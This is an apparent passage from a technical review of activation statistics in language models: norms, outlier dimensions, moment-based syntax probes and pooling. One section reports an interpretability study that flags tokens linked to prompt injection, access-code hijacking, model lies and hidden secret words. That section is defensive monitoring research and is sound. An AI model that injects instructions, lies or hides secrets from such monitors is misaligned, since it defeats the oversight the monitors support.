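In the regressions on GPT-2 and Pythia, the norm predicted next-token entropy with an $R^2$ of about 0.05. Model family does not seem to explain the difference, because the same regression on the older Qwen-2.5-7B gave 0.042. The choice of measure probably matters more, since tokens with massive activations can ruin a linear fit but barely affect ranks. The layers also differ, as the regressions used a middle layer, where massive activations dominate. These activations are often weaker near the output. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share of the variance falls from 93% at layer 12 to 11% at the last layer.

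Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model's performance depends on its high-norm vectors. In the last quarter of the layers of Qwen3-14B, they shrank unusually long vectors to a tenth of their length. This lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks much more than shrinking the same number of random vectors did. But shrinking a long vector removes more than shrinking a short one by the same proportion, and attention sinks have some of the longest vectors. Damaging a sink could hurt the model's performance whether or not it was reasoning. A better control would shrink random vectors by the same absolute amount, with the sinks left alone.

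They also built three methods that use the norm to improve answers, with an average relative gain of 4.51% across benchmarks. One method generates several responses and picks the one with the highest total norm, summed over tokens and over the later two-thirds of the layers. This total grows with every token, so the method tends to pick longer responses. Length also affects their finding that harder benchmarks produce higher total norms, since models usually write more about harder problems. Averaging over tokens would separate the effect of length from differences in the norm per token.

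Zhang and colleagues found that norm statistics vary with both the subject and the difficulty of a task, and they do not consider the norm a complete measure of reasoning.

### Norm as a guide to informative tokens

The norm can also help decide which tokens to examine. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a method that translates a token's activation vector into a short written explanation. Each explanation takes about 130 tokens to generate, so explaining every token of a long conversation takes a lot of compute. They generated 4.7 million explanations, had another language model judge whether each one described the threat under investigation, and tested which easily computed signals could have predicted those judgments.

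One signal was the norm divided by the median norm. The table gives its AUROC, where a value below 0.5 means that shorter vectors were more informative.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions injected into a text | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.345 |
| Hijacking attacks on a model that guards an access code | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.642 |
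| Lies told by the model | not tested | not tested | 0.556 | 0.382 |
| Models trained to hide a secret word | 0.381 | 0.483 | 0.416 | 0.690 |

The norm carries some information in most cases, but whether high or low values are the useful signal varies between datasets and even between models on the same dataset. For injected instructions, a longer vector was the better sign of an injection in both Gemma models, and a shorter one was in the other two. Using the norm this way would require labelled examples for each model and each threat to establish whether high or low values indicate the threat.

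The ratio of a vector's largest value to its typical value, a permutation-invariant statistic, behaves similarly. In Qwen2.5-7B it had an AUROC of 0.767 for the hidden word and 0.239 for injected instructions, which is 0.761 with the sign reversed. The ratio can therefore be a fairly good signal within one task but badly misleading if it is read the same way in another.

A baseline that used only the structure of the conversation, without activations, beat the best of 13 individual signals in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. Its inputs included whether a token belongs to the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them, and the token's position in the sequence. Its AUROC ranged from 0.649 to 0.943. Relative norm was the best signal in one of the other two combinations, with an AUROC of 0.719 against the baseline's 0.709.

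Massive activations also caused signals with a high AUROC to rank an unhelpful token first. Torrielli and colleagues tested the share of a vector's squared norm that lies in a few dominant coordinates. This share had the highest AUROC of any signal, 0.796 for the hidden word in Qwen2.5-7B. But in three of the four models with a hidden word, the best single signal always ranked a token with massive activations first, and that token's explanation never mentioned the word. One bad token among hundreds barely changes the AUROC, but someone who can generate only one explanation would get the one for that token. Combining two signals solved the problem, and the top-ranked explanation was then relevant in 59% to 77% of conversations.

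These results are compatible with PC1's failure at text classification. The four classification tasks involve sorting whole texts by topic or by how the writer feels. Zhang et al. and Torrielli et al. compare tokens or responses by what the model is doing with them, in chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. A vector's length could reflect how uncertain the model is about the next word without revealing whether the text is about sport or business.

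### What this means for moderate tail values

Levinson's classifier used tens of moderately extreme values per layer, and neither PC1 nor the norm is a good substitute for them. PC1 is a single direction that mostly separates massive tokens from the rest. The norm cannot distinguish one large value from many medium ones. A side peak in the histogram can shift without much effect on PC1 or the norm.

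Removing PC1 did not reduce the probes' accuracy, but they could still use every other coordinate. Their 80% accuracy in GPT-2 could therefore come from the centre of the distribution, the tails or both.

The results make it less likely that massive activations account for Levinson's scores. If PC1 cannot identify a text's topic, a histogram that mainly reflects PC1 should not either. But the study reports only averages over the four tasks, which could hide a weak signal in one of them. If GPT-2's PC1 probe did no better than guessing on the other three tasks, its accuracy on the four news topics could be as high as about 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Levinson's subject scores were low in absolute terms, so a signal of this size would matter.

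To test directly whether the moderate tail values carry a signal of their own, one could run the tails-only classifier before and after removing PC1, leaving out massive tokens both times. AG News would be a good dataset for this test because its topics resemble Levinson's subjects and people wrote its texts.

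## Classifying sentences from one outlier coordinate

In pretrained GPT-2, the component along PC1 classified texts no better than always naming the largest class. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, had earlier used a single coordinate of GPT-2 to separate positive from negative film reviews with 91.69% accuracy. But they had first fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of the same task, which probably explains most of the difference.

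### The threshold rule

Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models: GPT-2, three Pythia models, and BERT with three of its relatives (ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa). They used five tasks with two classes each:

- SST-2: whether a film review is positive or negative
- QNLI: whether a sentence answers a given question
- RTE: whether one sentence follows from another
- MRPC: whether two sentences mean the same
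- QQP: whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same

A fine-tuned model turns each input into one last-layer vector. Rudman and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its variance across inputs is at least five times the average variance of all coordinates. Their rule reads only the coordinate with the highest variance, $\rho$:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

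Here $x_\rho$ is the input's value at that coordinate and $\mu_\rho$ is the coordinate's mean over 500 training examples. The offset $\varepsilon$ is the value from −50 to 50, in steps of 0.5, that gives the highest training accuracy. If class 1 has the lower values after fine-tuning, the rule swaps the two labels.

For example, suppose there are only eight training reviews, with these invented values at the most variable coordinate:

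| Class | Values |
|---|---|
| Negative (0) | −48, −41, −37, 14 |
| Positive (1) | 22, 39, 44, 47 |

The mean is 5. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the threshold is also 5, and the rule labels seven of the eight reviews correctly but mislabels the negative review with a value of 14 as positive. Any offset $\varepsilon$ from 9 to 16.5 gets all eight right. With an offset of 9, the threshold is 14, so the rule labels a new review with a value of 30 positive and one with a value of −20 negative. The rule doesn't use the other 767 coordinates.

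### How much one coordinate keeps

The table gives accuracy first for the full fine-tuned model, then for the one-coordinate rule. Each score is an average over four training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | GPT-2 | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.77 / 91.69% | 87.30 / 72.62% | 89.25 / 86.64% | 94.53 / 92.19% |
| QNLI | 87.80 / 85.90% | 80.14 / 62.93% | 85.41 / 82.87% | 91.41 / 91.41% |
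| RTE | 61.64 / 59.74% | 55.14 / 53.97% | 61.82 / 50.00% | 71.88 / 47.66% |
| MRPC | 78.92 / 74.08% | 70.71 / 68.75% | 74.69 / 68.26% | 79.68 / 63.28% |
| QQP | 89.38 / 86.91% | 86.88 / 70.93% | 89.12 / 85.77% | 85.94 / 80.47% |
| Average | 81.90 / 79.66% | 76.23 / 65.84% | 80.06 / 74.71% | 84.69 / 75.02% |

GPT-2's performance drops little on any task. The averages for Pythia don't show the large differences between tasks, especially in Pythia-410M, where the rule matches the full model on QNLI but does no better than chance on RTE. Among the other models, ALBERT's average dropped from 85.38% to 80.13%, and BERT's dropped from 83.58% to 69.43%.

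Rudman and colleagues report the losses as percentages of the full model's score, which are larger than the differences in percentage points. On RTE, Pythia-410M drops 24.22 points from the full model's 71.88, which they list as a 33.69% loss.

Neither measure accounts for the accuracy of always choosing the larger class, which is 68.38% on MRPC. GPT-2's relative loss in accuracy there is only 6.13%, but using the single coordinate cuts its lead over that baseline by about half, from 10.5 points to 5.7. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the single-coordinate rule scores below the baseline.

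The Pythia-410M results also seem to come from a very small test set. Every score is a multiple of 1/128. For instance, 91.41% is 117 out of 128 and 47.66% is 61 out of 128. Averages over four runs would look like this if each run used just 32 test examples, which is also the training batch size. With 128 predictions, the standard error is 4.4 points for a score near 50% and 2.5 points for a score near 91%. So the score below 50% on RTE is consistent with guessing, and the true loss on QNLI could be several points despite the perfect match.

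Rudman and colleagues also applied the rule to every coordinate in turn. Accuracy generally rose with a coordinate's variance, although on RTE and MRPC the relationship was weak or absent in some models. The most variable coordinate was not always the best. In BERT, its accuracy on QNLI was 22.66% lower than the full model's in relative terms, while the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance was only 0.56% lower. In Pythia-410M, the best coordinate beat the full model on QNLI and QQP, but this may be luck, given 1,024 coordinates to choose from and so few test examples.

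### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that its last-layer vectors are easy to sort by label. This can make a coordinate more variable. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their means at coordinate $i$ differ by $\delta_i$, and the values within each class have variance $s_i^2$. The coordinate's total variance is then

$$\mathrm{var}_i = s_i^2 + \frac{\delta_i^2}{4}$$

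Moving the classes apart raises $\delta_i$ and therefore the variance. Choosing the most variable coordinate of a fine-tuned model therefore partly selects for class separation, even without using the labels. If the values in each class are Gaussian with the same spread, an accuracy of 91.69% requires a gap of about 2.8 within-class standard deviations, and the label accounts for about two thirds of the coordinate's variance. The link between separation and variance could also explain why more variable coordinates tend to be more accurate.

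Other studies have also found that fine-tuning separates classes. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked the centres of three part-of-speech classes in BERT's last layer, which started close together and moved apart in different directions. An extreme form of this is neural collapse, in which the last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024). *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented it in classifiers trained for a long time. After complete collapse, two classes vary only along the line between their means. Rudman and colleagues trained for only two to five passes over the data, so complete collapse is unlikely, but even partial collapse would help a classifier that uses a single number.

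*How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) found that fine-tuning greatly increases the number of directions along which the embedding vectors are stretched out. These directions carry essential linguistic knowledge after fine-tuning, but not in the pretrained model.

This does not explain why the answer ends up in a single coordinate instead of a direction that mixes many. In GPT-2, fine-tuning apparently reuses coordinates that were already prominent. The three most variable coordinates are the same before and after fine-tuning, and the highest variance rises from 619 to 3,512 on average. In Pythia, the highest variance falls instead, from 32.7 to 9.9 in Pythia-160M and from 12.2 to 6.5 in Pythia-410M. No coordinate of Pythia-160M is an outlier in more than 70% of the fine-tuning runs. Rudman and colleagues do not know why the most variable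 coordinate holds the answer in some models but not in others.

An earlier experiment on BERT suggests that the task does not depend on anything stored in the outlier dimensions before fine-tuning. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled BERT's two outlier dimensions in every layer. Disabling them after fine-tuning lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. BERT normally relies heavily on these dimensions once fine-tuned, but it can learn the tasks almost as well using others.

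The 91.69% accuracy therefore does not show that pretrained GPT-2 encodes the sentiment of a review in one coordinate. Fitting the same threshold to the same coordinate before fine-tuning would test this, but Rudman and colleagues report no such scores. The failure of PC1 suggests that accuracy before fine-tuning would be low, although that experiment used a middle layer and averaged over tokens.

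### A known coordinate is easier to read than a histogram

Unlike the threshold rule, Levinson's classifier had to work with models that had not been trained on Levinson's labels and without information about which coordinate a value came from.

The second difference can matter a lot, because a coordinate can be an outlier dimension without producing tail values. A coordinate with five times the average variance has a standard deviation only about 2.24 times the typical one. If the other 767 coordinates of a vector are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1, about 19 of them will be at least 2.24 away from zero, so a value of 2.24 at the outlier dimension does not stand out. The threshold rule can still use that value, because the rule depends only on that coordinate.

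Fine-tuned GPT-2 may be an exception. Its most variable coordinate has a standard deviation of about 59, so in many sentences it could be the largest or smallest value in the vector. A histogram, or even just the maximum and minimum, might then be enough to recognise a positive review. This would be worth testing because one coordinate is known to contain the correct answer, so the test would show how much information a permutation-invariant statistic loses.

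### Outlier dimensions in pretrained models

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), published as *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied outlier dimensions without fine-tuning. It examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Pythia-12B but none of the smaller Pythia models.

Each model processed 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words, producing for each passage the last-layer vector from which it predicts the next token. The absolute values of all coordinates on all passages were then ranked together. A coordinate counts as an outlier dimension if its median absolute value falls in the top 1% of this ranking, so it must be extreme on at least half of the passages. At most 2% of coordinates can meet this condition. For Pythia-12B, that limit is 102 of 5,120 coordinates, and 36 meet the condition.

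This definition depends on a coordinate's size, while the one in Rudman and colleagues depends on its variance. A coordinate that always equals 50 would be an outlier under the first definition but not the second, and its value would contain no information about the text.

To find out what the 36 coordinates do, Macocco and colleagues set either these or all the others to zero:

| Coordinates kept in Pythia-12B's last layer | Accuracy at predicting the next token | Different tokens predicted |
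|---|---|---|
| All 5,120 | 43.0% | 7,504 |
| All except the 36 outliers | 34.3% | 11,116 |
| Only the 36 outliers | 4.7% | 195 |
| Only 36 random coordinates | below 0.1% | about 7,250 |

Removing 36 random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. With only the outliers left, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages and "a" for 5,015. Those two words are the right answer 7.5% of the time, so the model still got some predictions right. Without the outliers, the model predicted common words less often and rare words more often. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions support the prediction of frequent tokens.

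They also worked out how. A model scores each candidate token $t$ by multiplying its last-layer vector $c$ with a learned vector $u_t$, and the sum splits into two parts:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i\,u_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i\,u_{t,i}$$

where $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. When Pythia-12B predicts one of its favoured common tokens, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When the right word is "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the score of "the", but the other coordinates add more to "States" and it wins. The outliers behave like a constant bonus for common words, which the rest of the vector overrules when the context calls for something else.

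The model learns to predict common words before it has these coordinates. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B has a single outlier dimension but already predicts words like "the" and "and" too often. The outliers take over the job later:

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
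| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

Five of the eight models fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, apparently because their contributions to the scores cancel out. In Stable-12B, removing them lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens instead of more. Outlier dimensions therefore don't have the same role in every model, and the result for Pythia-12B may not hold for Pythia-160M.

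If this holds, a last-layer outlier dimension is a poor indicator of a text's topic or sentiment. Its value changes little with context, and the changes are related to how common the next word is. PC1 is also related to token frequency in Pythia-1.4B, but it comes from massive activations, and Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers they studied.

### Do outlier dimensions help or harm?

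Many early papers treated outlier dimensions as a defect. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that these dimensions distort cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. After removing three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities accounted for only 23% of the variance in the old ones. These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Setting one of them to zero in the last layer hardly affected GPT-2's predictions.

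Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After standardization, the similarities agreed better with human judgments of word similarity in almost all layers of the four models they tested. So the activations already contained the information about word meaning, but the outlier dimensions had obscured it in the similarity scores.

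Kovaleva and colleagues raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity more than 300-fold by disabling six of these coordinates in every layer at once, which seems to contradict the claim that GPT-2 hardly uses them. But Timkey and van Schijndel changed only one coordinate, at one late layer. Disabling a single coordinate throughout GPT-2 Large raised the prediction error only from 3.0 to 3.2. The intermediate layers may rely heavily on a coordinate that has very little effect on the final prediction.

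Findings on frequent words conflict in a similar way. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that BERT predicts common tokens more often when its outlier dimensions are disabled, the opposite of what happens in Pythia-12B. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT has a different architecture and that the two studies identify outliers differently. The extent of the damage may also matter, because Puccetti and colleagues disabled the dimensions in all layers, and a badly damaged model may predict mostly common words.

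In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) most directly challenge the view that outliers are harmful. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, adding a term to the training objective that spreads the variance more or less evenly over directions. Concentrating the variance in fewer directions raised scores in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Spreading it more evenly tended to lower them, although many researchers had expected it to help.

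The gains were small, at most 1.2 points, and many were within the variation between random seeds. Rudman and Eickhoff also tried several strengths of the extra term and kept the best, which gave their method more chances than ordinary fine-tuning. The finding that an even spread does harm is more convincing. A possible reason, based on the variance formula above, is that separating two classes requires extra variance along the line between them, so a penalty on uneven variance works against the task. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that this may not apply to pretraining, where the model has much more time to adapt.

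*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers need outliers during training because the outliers rescale the other values. It reports that, in four recent large models, some coordinates are large for most tokens. One of the models has no clear massive activations, and none of its activations exceeds 38.5, but a single coordinate is still larger than all the others across tokens.

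A model may need a coordinate for rescaling, or as a constant bonus for common words, even if the coordinate contains no information about the text. Most of the experiments on pretrained models cannot show whether the model uses such information, because setting a coordinate to zero removes both its constant part and the part that varies with the input. Replacing the outlier dimensions of GPT-2 and Pythia with their averages, as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations, would show how much the models use the varying part.

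## Detecting syntax from four moments of the activations

The words in a text largely reveal its language, topic and sentiment. Word order is a harder test for a summary statistic, because two sentences can contain exactly the same words. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) tried to tell two Greek word orders apart using only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of a model's activations. The method worked in the middle layers of three models with 8 billion parameters. They also claim that late layers recode the non-standard order towards the standard one, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

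### Two orders with one meaning

Greek case endings show which noun is the subject, so the subject can come before or after the verb without changing who does what. One of the study's sentences means "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". Its two versions differ only after the word for "that":

| Order | Word-by-word translation |
|---|---|
| Canonical (subject before verb) | The teacher that the student likes leaves |
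| Non-canonical (verb before subject) | The teacher that likes the student leaves |

In English, the second version would reverse who likes whom, but in Greek the student likes the teacher in both versions. The main experiment used 128 sentences generated from templates, and a larger run used 1,024.

For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced the activations of all tokens after "that" to four numbers. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers. This probe has only four weights and an offset, so it can hardly memorise 128 sentences. The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model with the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two were fine-tuned variants.

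Both versions have the same tokens after "that", and models of this type do not add position to the embeddings. The four statistics therefore start out identical, so vocabulary cannot explain a success here. They can differ in later layers only through attention, because the tokens have different words to their left. For instance, "likes" can attend to "the student" in the first version but not in the second.

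The task is still easy given the tokens in order. A program that checks whether a verb follows "that" would classify every example correctly, and a probe on the full vectors might too. The study reports no full-vector probe, so it is unknown how much is lost by using only the four moments.

### How a table becomes four numbers

The activations of one sentence at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each of 4,096 coordinates. Zacharopoulos and colleagues write that they computed the moments "over the token dimension". Taken literally, this gives four moments for each coordinate, or 16,384 numbers in total, but their probe received only four numbers, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

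There are at least three ways to fill the gap, and they can disagree completely. The table shows the variance for two tokens with two coordinates each:

| Vectors of the two tokens | All values pooled | Variance per coordinate, then averaged | Each token averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) and (3, −3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) and (−3, 3) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Pooling all values would make the method similar to Levinson's histograms, where a coordinate with a constant extreme value affects the result. Averaging the variance of each coordinate would ignore such constants and measure only how much the vectors change from token to token. The paper's wording fits the second version best. Both versions discard the order of the tokens and which coordinate each value came from, so the probe can detect word order only from its effect on the vectors.

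Massive activations can dominate variance and kurtosis, but they are probably less of a problem here. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the start of the text, and the probe used only tokens after "that".

### The middle-layer peak

The probe performed above chance from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. The larger set of sentences and the two other models gave the same overall pattern. A probe trained at one layer between about 5 and 19 also worked at many of the other layers in that range, so the moments seem to reflect word order similarly throughout.

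As a check, Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the tokens up to and including "that", and its accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. This result was almost inevitable, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the two versions are identical up to that point, so their activations are identical too. The check can reveal a mistake in the code or mislabelled data, but it doesn't test what the later activations represent.

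The decline in the late layers is also ambiguous. It looks similar to the results of earlier studies, in which probes on full vectors recovered less syntactic information near the output. But a few coordinates that grow with depth could dominate the four moments and mask the difference, even if the full vectors still contained it.

### Do late layers recode word order?

To find out what happens in the late layers, Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and applied it to the earlier layers. Across the early layers where it performed significantly below chance, it labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences canonical. They interpret this as a sign that late layers shift word order towards the canonical form.

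However, the probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences canonical. Its accuracy was therefore the average of 98.0% and 0.7%, or about 49.3%, which is about what a rule that always answers "canonical" would get. If the early layers had the opposite code, the probe should have mislabelled most canonical sentences as well, and its accuracy should have been close to zero.

A shifted threshold is enough to produce such rates. Suppose the probe uses only kurtosis, and that in late layers canonical sentences have a kurtosis of 11 and non-canonical ones 9. The probe learns to answer "canonical" above 10. If kurtosis is around 30 in the early layers, every sentence there is above the threshold:

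| Early layers (invented values) | Canonical | Non-canonical | Labelled canonical | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as late layers | 31 | 29 | all | 50% | 1 |
| No difference | 30 | 30 | all | 50% | 0.5 |
| Opposite direction | 29 | 31 | all | 50% | 0 |

The labels are identical in all three cases, even though the early layers contain the same code in the first case, no code in the second and a reversed code in the third. The reported rates are nearly as uninformative, because they are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.98.

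Zacharopoulos and colleagues consider three other explanations: lost information, compressed features and a mismatch between probe and layer. They reject the mismatch because it should cause noisy errors, and the errors they found were nearly deterministic. But a change in the typical size of the features causes this kind of uniform error.

How they normalized the features also matters. They subtracted the median and divided by the spread. If they had done this separately at each layer, the early values would have been centred, and roughly half of the sentences should have landed on each side of the threshold. Almost all landed on one side, so they probably used the same normalization for several layers.

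The AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A value below 0.5 means that the late-layer probe tends to rank early-layer sentences backwards. The weights also reverse. High values of the moments mostly predicted non-canonical order in early and middle layers, and mostly canonical order after about layer 22.

These two findings are not independent, because a probe whose weights have the opposite sign will rank sentences backwards. Additional early layers are not separate confirmations either, because layers 5 to 19 share a format, and a probe that fails this way at one of them will probably fail at the others.

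Noise may also have determined the sign of the late weights, since the late layers contain little signal. The study measures sign as the share of positive weights minus the share of negative ones, so a tiny weight counts as much as a large one. With four weights, this measure can take only five values. The result was repeated with 1,024 sentences and in two other models, which makes pure chance less likely, though the models are closely related and all the sentences come from the same templates.

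So the relation between word order and the four moments probably reverses with depth. If the model were instead converting non-canonical sentences into canonical ones, the two versions would come to look alike, but a reversal leaves them different.

The late layers might instead reflect the model's prediction of the next word. After "likes", the canonical version continues with the main verb and the non-canonical version with "the student". If the size or spread of late activations depends on how predictable the next word is, the moments could reverse even if the model does not recode syntax.

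A simple test of the threshold problem would be to centre the features at each early layer before applying the late probe. If the ranking is strongly reversed, accuracy should then fall well below 50%. Testing whether the reversal concerns canonical order in particular would require sentences in which verb-first order is standard. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

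### Why shuffling can leave activation statistics unchanged

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to have found the opposite. They randomly shuffled the words of sentences in many languages and examined MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, as well as sparse autoencoder features. Shuffling barely changed how often these units were active or how strongly they favoured particular languages.

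Most of the same units also qualified as language-specific before and after shuffling. Verma and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of units found in both kinds of text by the number found in either. The overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Japanese and Thai. When, instead of shuffling the text, they wrote languages with non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, it was usually below 0.3. These statistics therefore depend strongly on the tokens in a text but only weakly on their order, which supports the suspicion that Levinson's high scores for Japanese are largely due to its tokens.

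Verma and colleagues measured something different from the Greek study. They counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero. If a neuron takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in normal text, and 3 and −3 equally often in shuffled text, it is active half the time in both, but its variance rises from 1 to 9. Model size does not explain the disagreement between the studies, since Verma and colleagues also found a high overlap after shuffling in Llama-3-8B.

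They also combined the tokens of around a thousand sentences per language in each dataset, and selected units for their response to a language. The Greek probe compared individual sentences, always with the same swap. A small but consistent difference can be enough for such a probe, whereas random shuffling produces many different orders whose effects may cancel in the average.

Some evidence from small models suggests that shuffling text can change similar statistics. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) studied cumulants, which are closely related to moments, in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 models. The higher cumulants for normal text rose through the intermediate layers, levelled off and declined slightly near the end, while those for shuffled text stayed close to zero.

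But these cumulants come from a formula for the entropy of the next-token prediction, not from the values in the residual stream. Shuffled text is also much harder to predict than normal text, so the cumulants may reflect predictability more than syntax.

### What full vectors reveal about grammar in small models

Probes on full activation vectors recover much grammatical information from GPT-2 Small. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on the residual stream at a word's last token to identify the word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share.

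| Depth in GPT-2 Small | Inflection accuracy | Gain over random labels | Lexeme accuracy | Gain over random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | 34.7 points | 84.0% | 10.0 points |
| 25% | 94.8% | 57.6 points | 73.7% | 17.1 points |
| 50% | 97.1% | 54.1 points | 67.1% | 15.2 points |
| 75% | 95.6% | 55.8 points | 61.8% | 13.4 points |
| 100% | 90.9% | 54.7 points | 53.0% | 12.1 points |

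Always choosing "singular", the largest of the eight inflection classes, would be right for only 36.2% of the words. The gain over random labels is how much more accurate the probe is than one trained on an arbitrary label for each word form. This gain is much smaller for lexemes than for inflection, so more of the lexeme accuracy could come from memorising words.

Inflection accuracy peaks at the middle layer, where PC1 accounts for nearly all the variance. The probe may therefore rely mostly on the small remaining variance, which would be easy to miss in statistics dominated by the largest values.

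But inflection is mostly a property of the word itself, and the probe is already 93.9% accurate at the start of the model. Agreement between words is closer to what linguists mean by syntax. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied agreement in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders rather than a probe trained on full vectors. They found features that differ between sentences identical except for a singular or plural subject, such as "man" or "men". They swapped the values of these features and measured the model's preference for singular or plural verbs.

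Nearly all the features they found on nouns mark the plural. Setting one feature of the embeddings to its singular value on a plural subject moved the model's verb preference 64% of the way towards singular. The reverse change moved it only 21% of the way towards plural. They conclude that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default.

If plural nouns carry an extra component, their vectors should be longer than those of otherwise identical singular nouns, but the difference could be tiny. For example, adding a component of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 50 gives a length of 50.25, an increase of 0.5%. A linear probe can measure along the direction of that component, while the norm mixes it with everything else that affects the vector's length.

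*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested a broader range of syntax in 25 models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Its probe subtracts the average final-layer vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and uses the resulting direction to classify new sentences. Li and Kim counted the probe as successful if it beat one trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

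Li and Kim found a clear separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models, and other properties of the sentences could not fully explain it. As a control, they also probed the token just before one sentence of a pair becomes ungrammatical, where the probe's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the shuffled-label probe's. The smallest models may still encode less syntax than larger ones, so if moments alone give a poor result in a small model, the summary may not be the cause.

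No published study appears to compare moments with full vectors on syntax in GPT-2 or Pythia. Li and Kim's data would suit such a test. In a pair like "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", a probe on the moments at the verb could succeed just by identifying the token. The full stop at the end is the same token in both sentences, so a difference in its moments would have to come from the preceding words. Comparing a probe trained on the four moments of the full stop's vector with one trained on the full vector would show how much grammatical information the moments keep. Both sentences of each pair would stay in the same data split.

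## Averaging, taking the maximum and taking the last token

The common ways to pool a sentence's token vectors into one are to take the vector of the last token, such as the final full stop, to average over all tokens, or to take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens. Unlike histograms and moments, all three keep a separate value for each coordinate. In GPT-2 and Pythia, averaging has worked best for classifying texts, although there are good reasons to expect the other two to work better on some tasks.

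### A three-token example

Let $h_{t,i}$ be the value of coordinate $i$ at token $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, define the three methods like this, in slightly different notation:

$$\text{mean}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{t,i}, \qquad \text{maximum}_i = \max_{t}\, h_{t,i}, \qquad \text{last}_i = h_{n,i}$$

The table applies them to three invented vectors with three coordinates each.

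| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Largest value in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Token 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Maximum | 9 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Last token | 2 | −1 | 1 | – |

Taking the maximum over tokens gives a row with one number per coordinate. Taking the largest value within each vector, which is closer to what Levinson studied, gives a column with one number per token. Swapping coordinates 1 and 2 in every vector changes the row from (9, 4, 1) to (4, 9, 1) but leaves the column unchanged. A good score with max pooling is therefore no evidence for magnitude coding, because the probe still has access to which coordinate each maximum came from.

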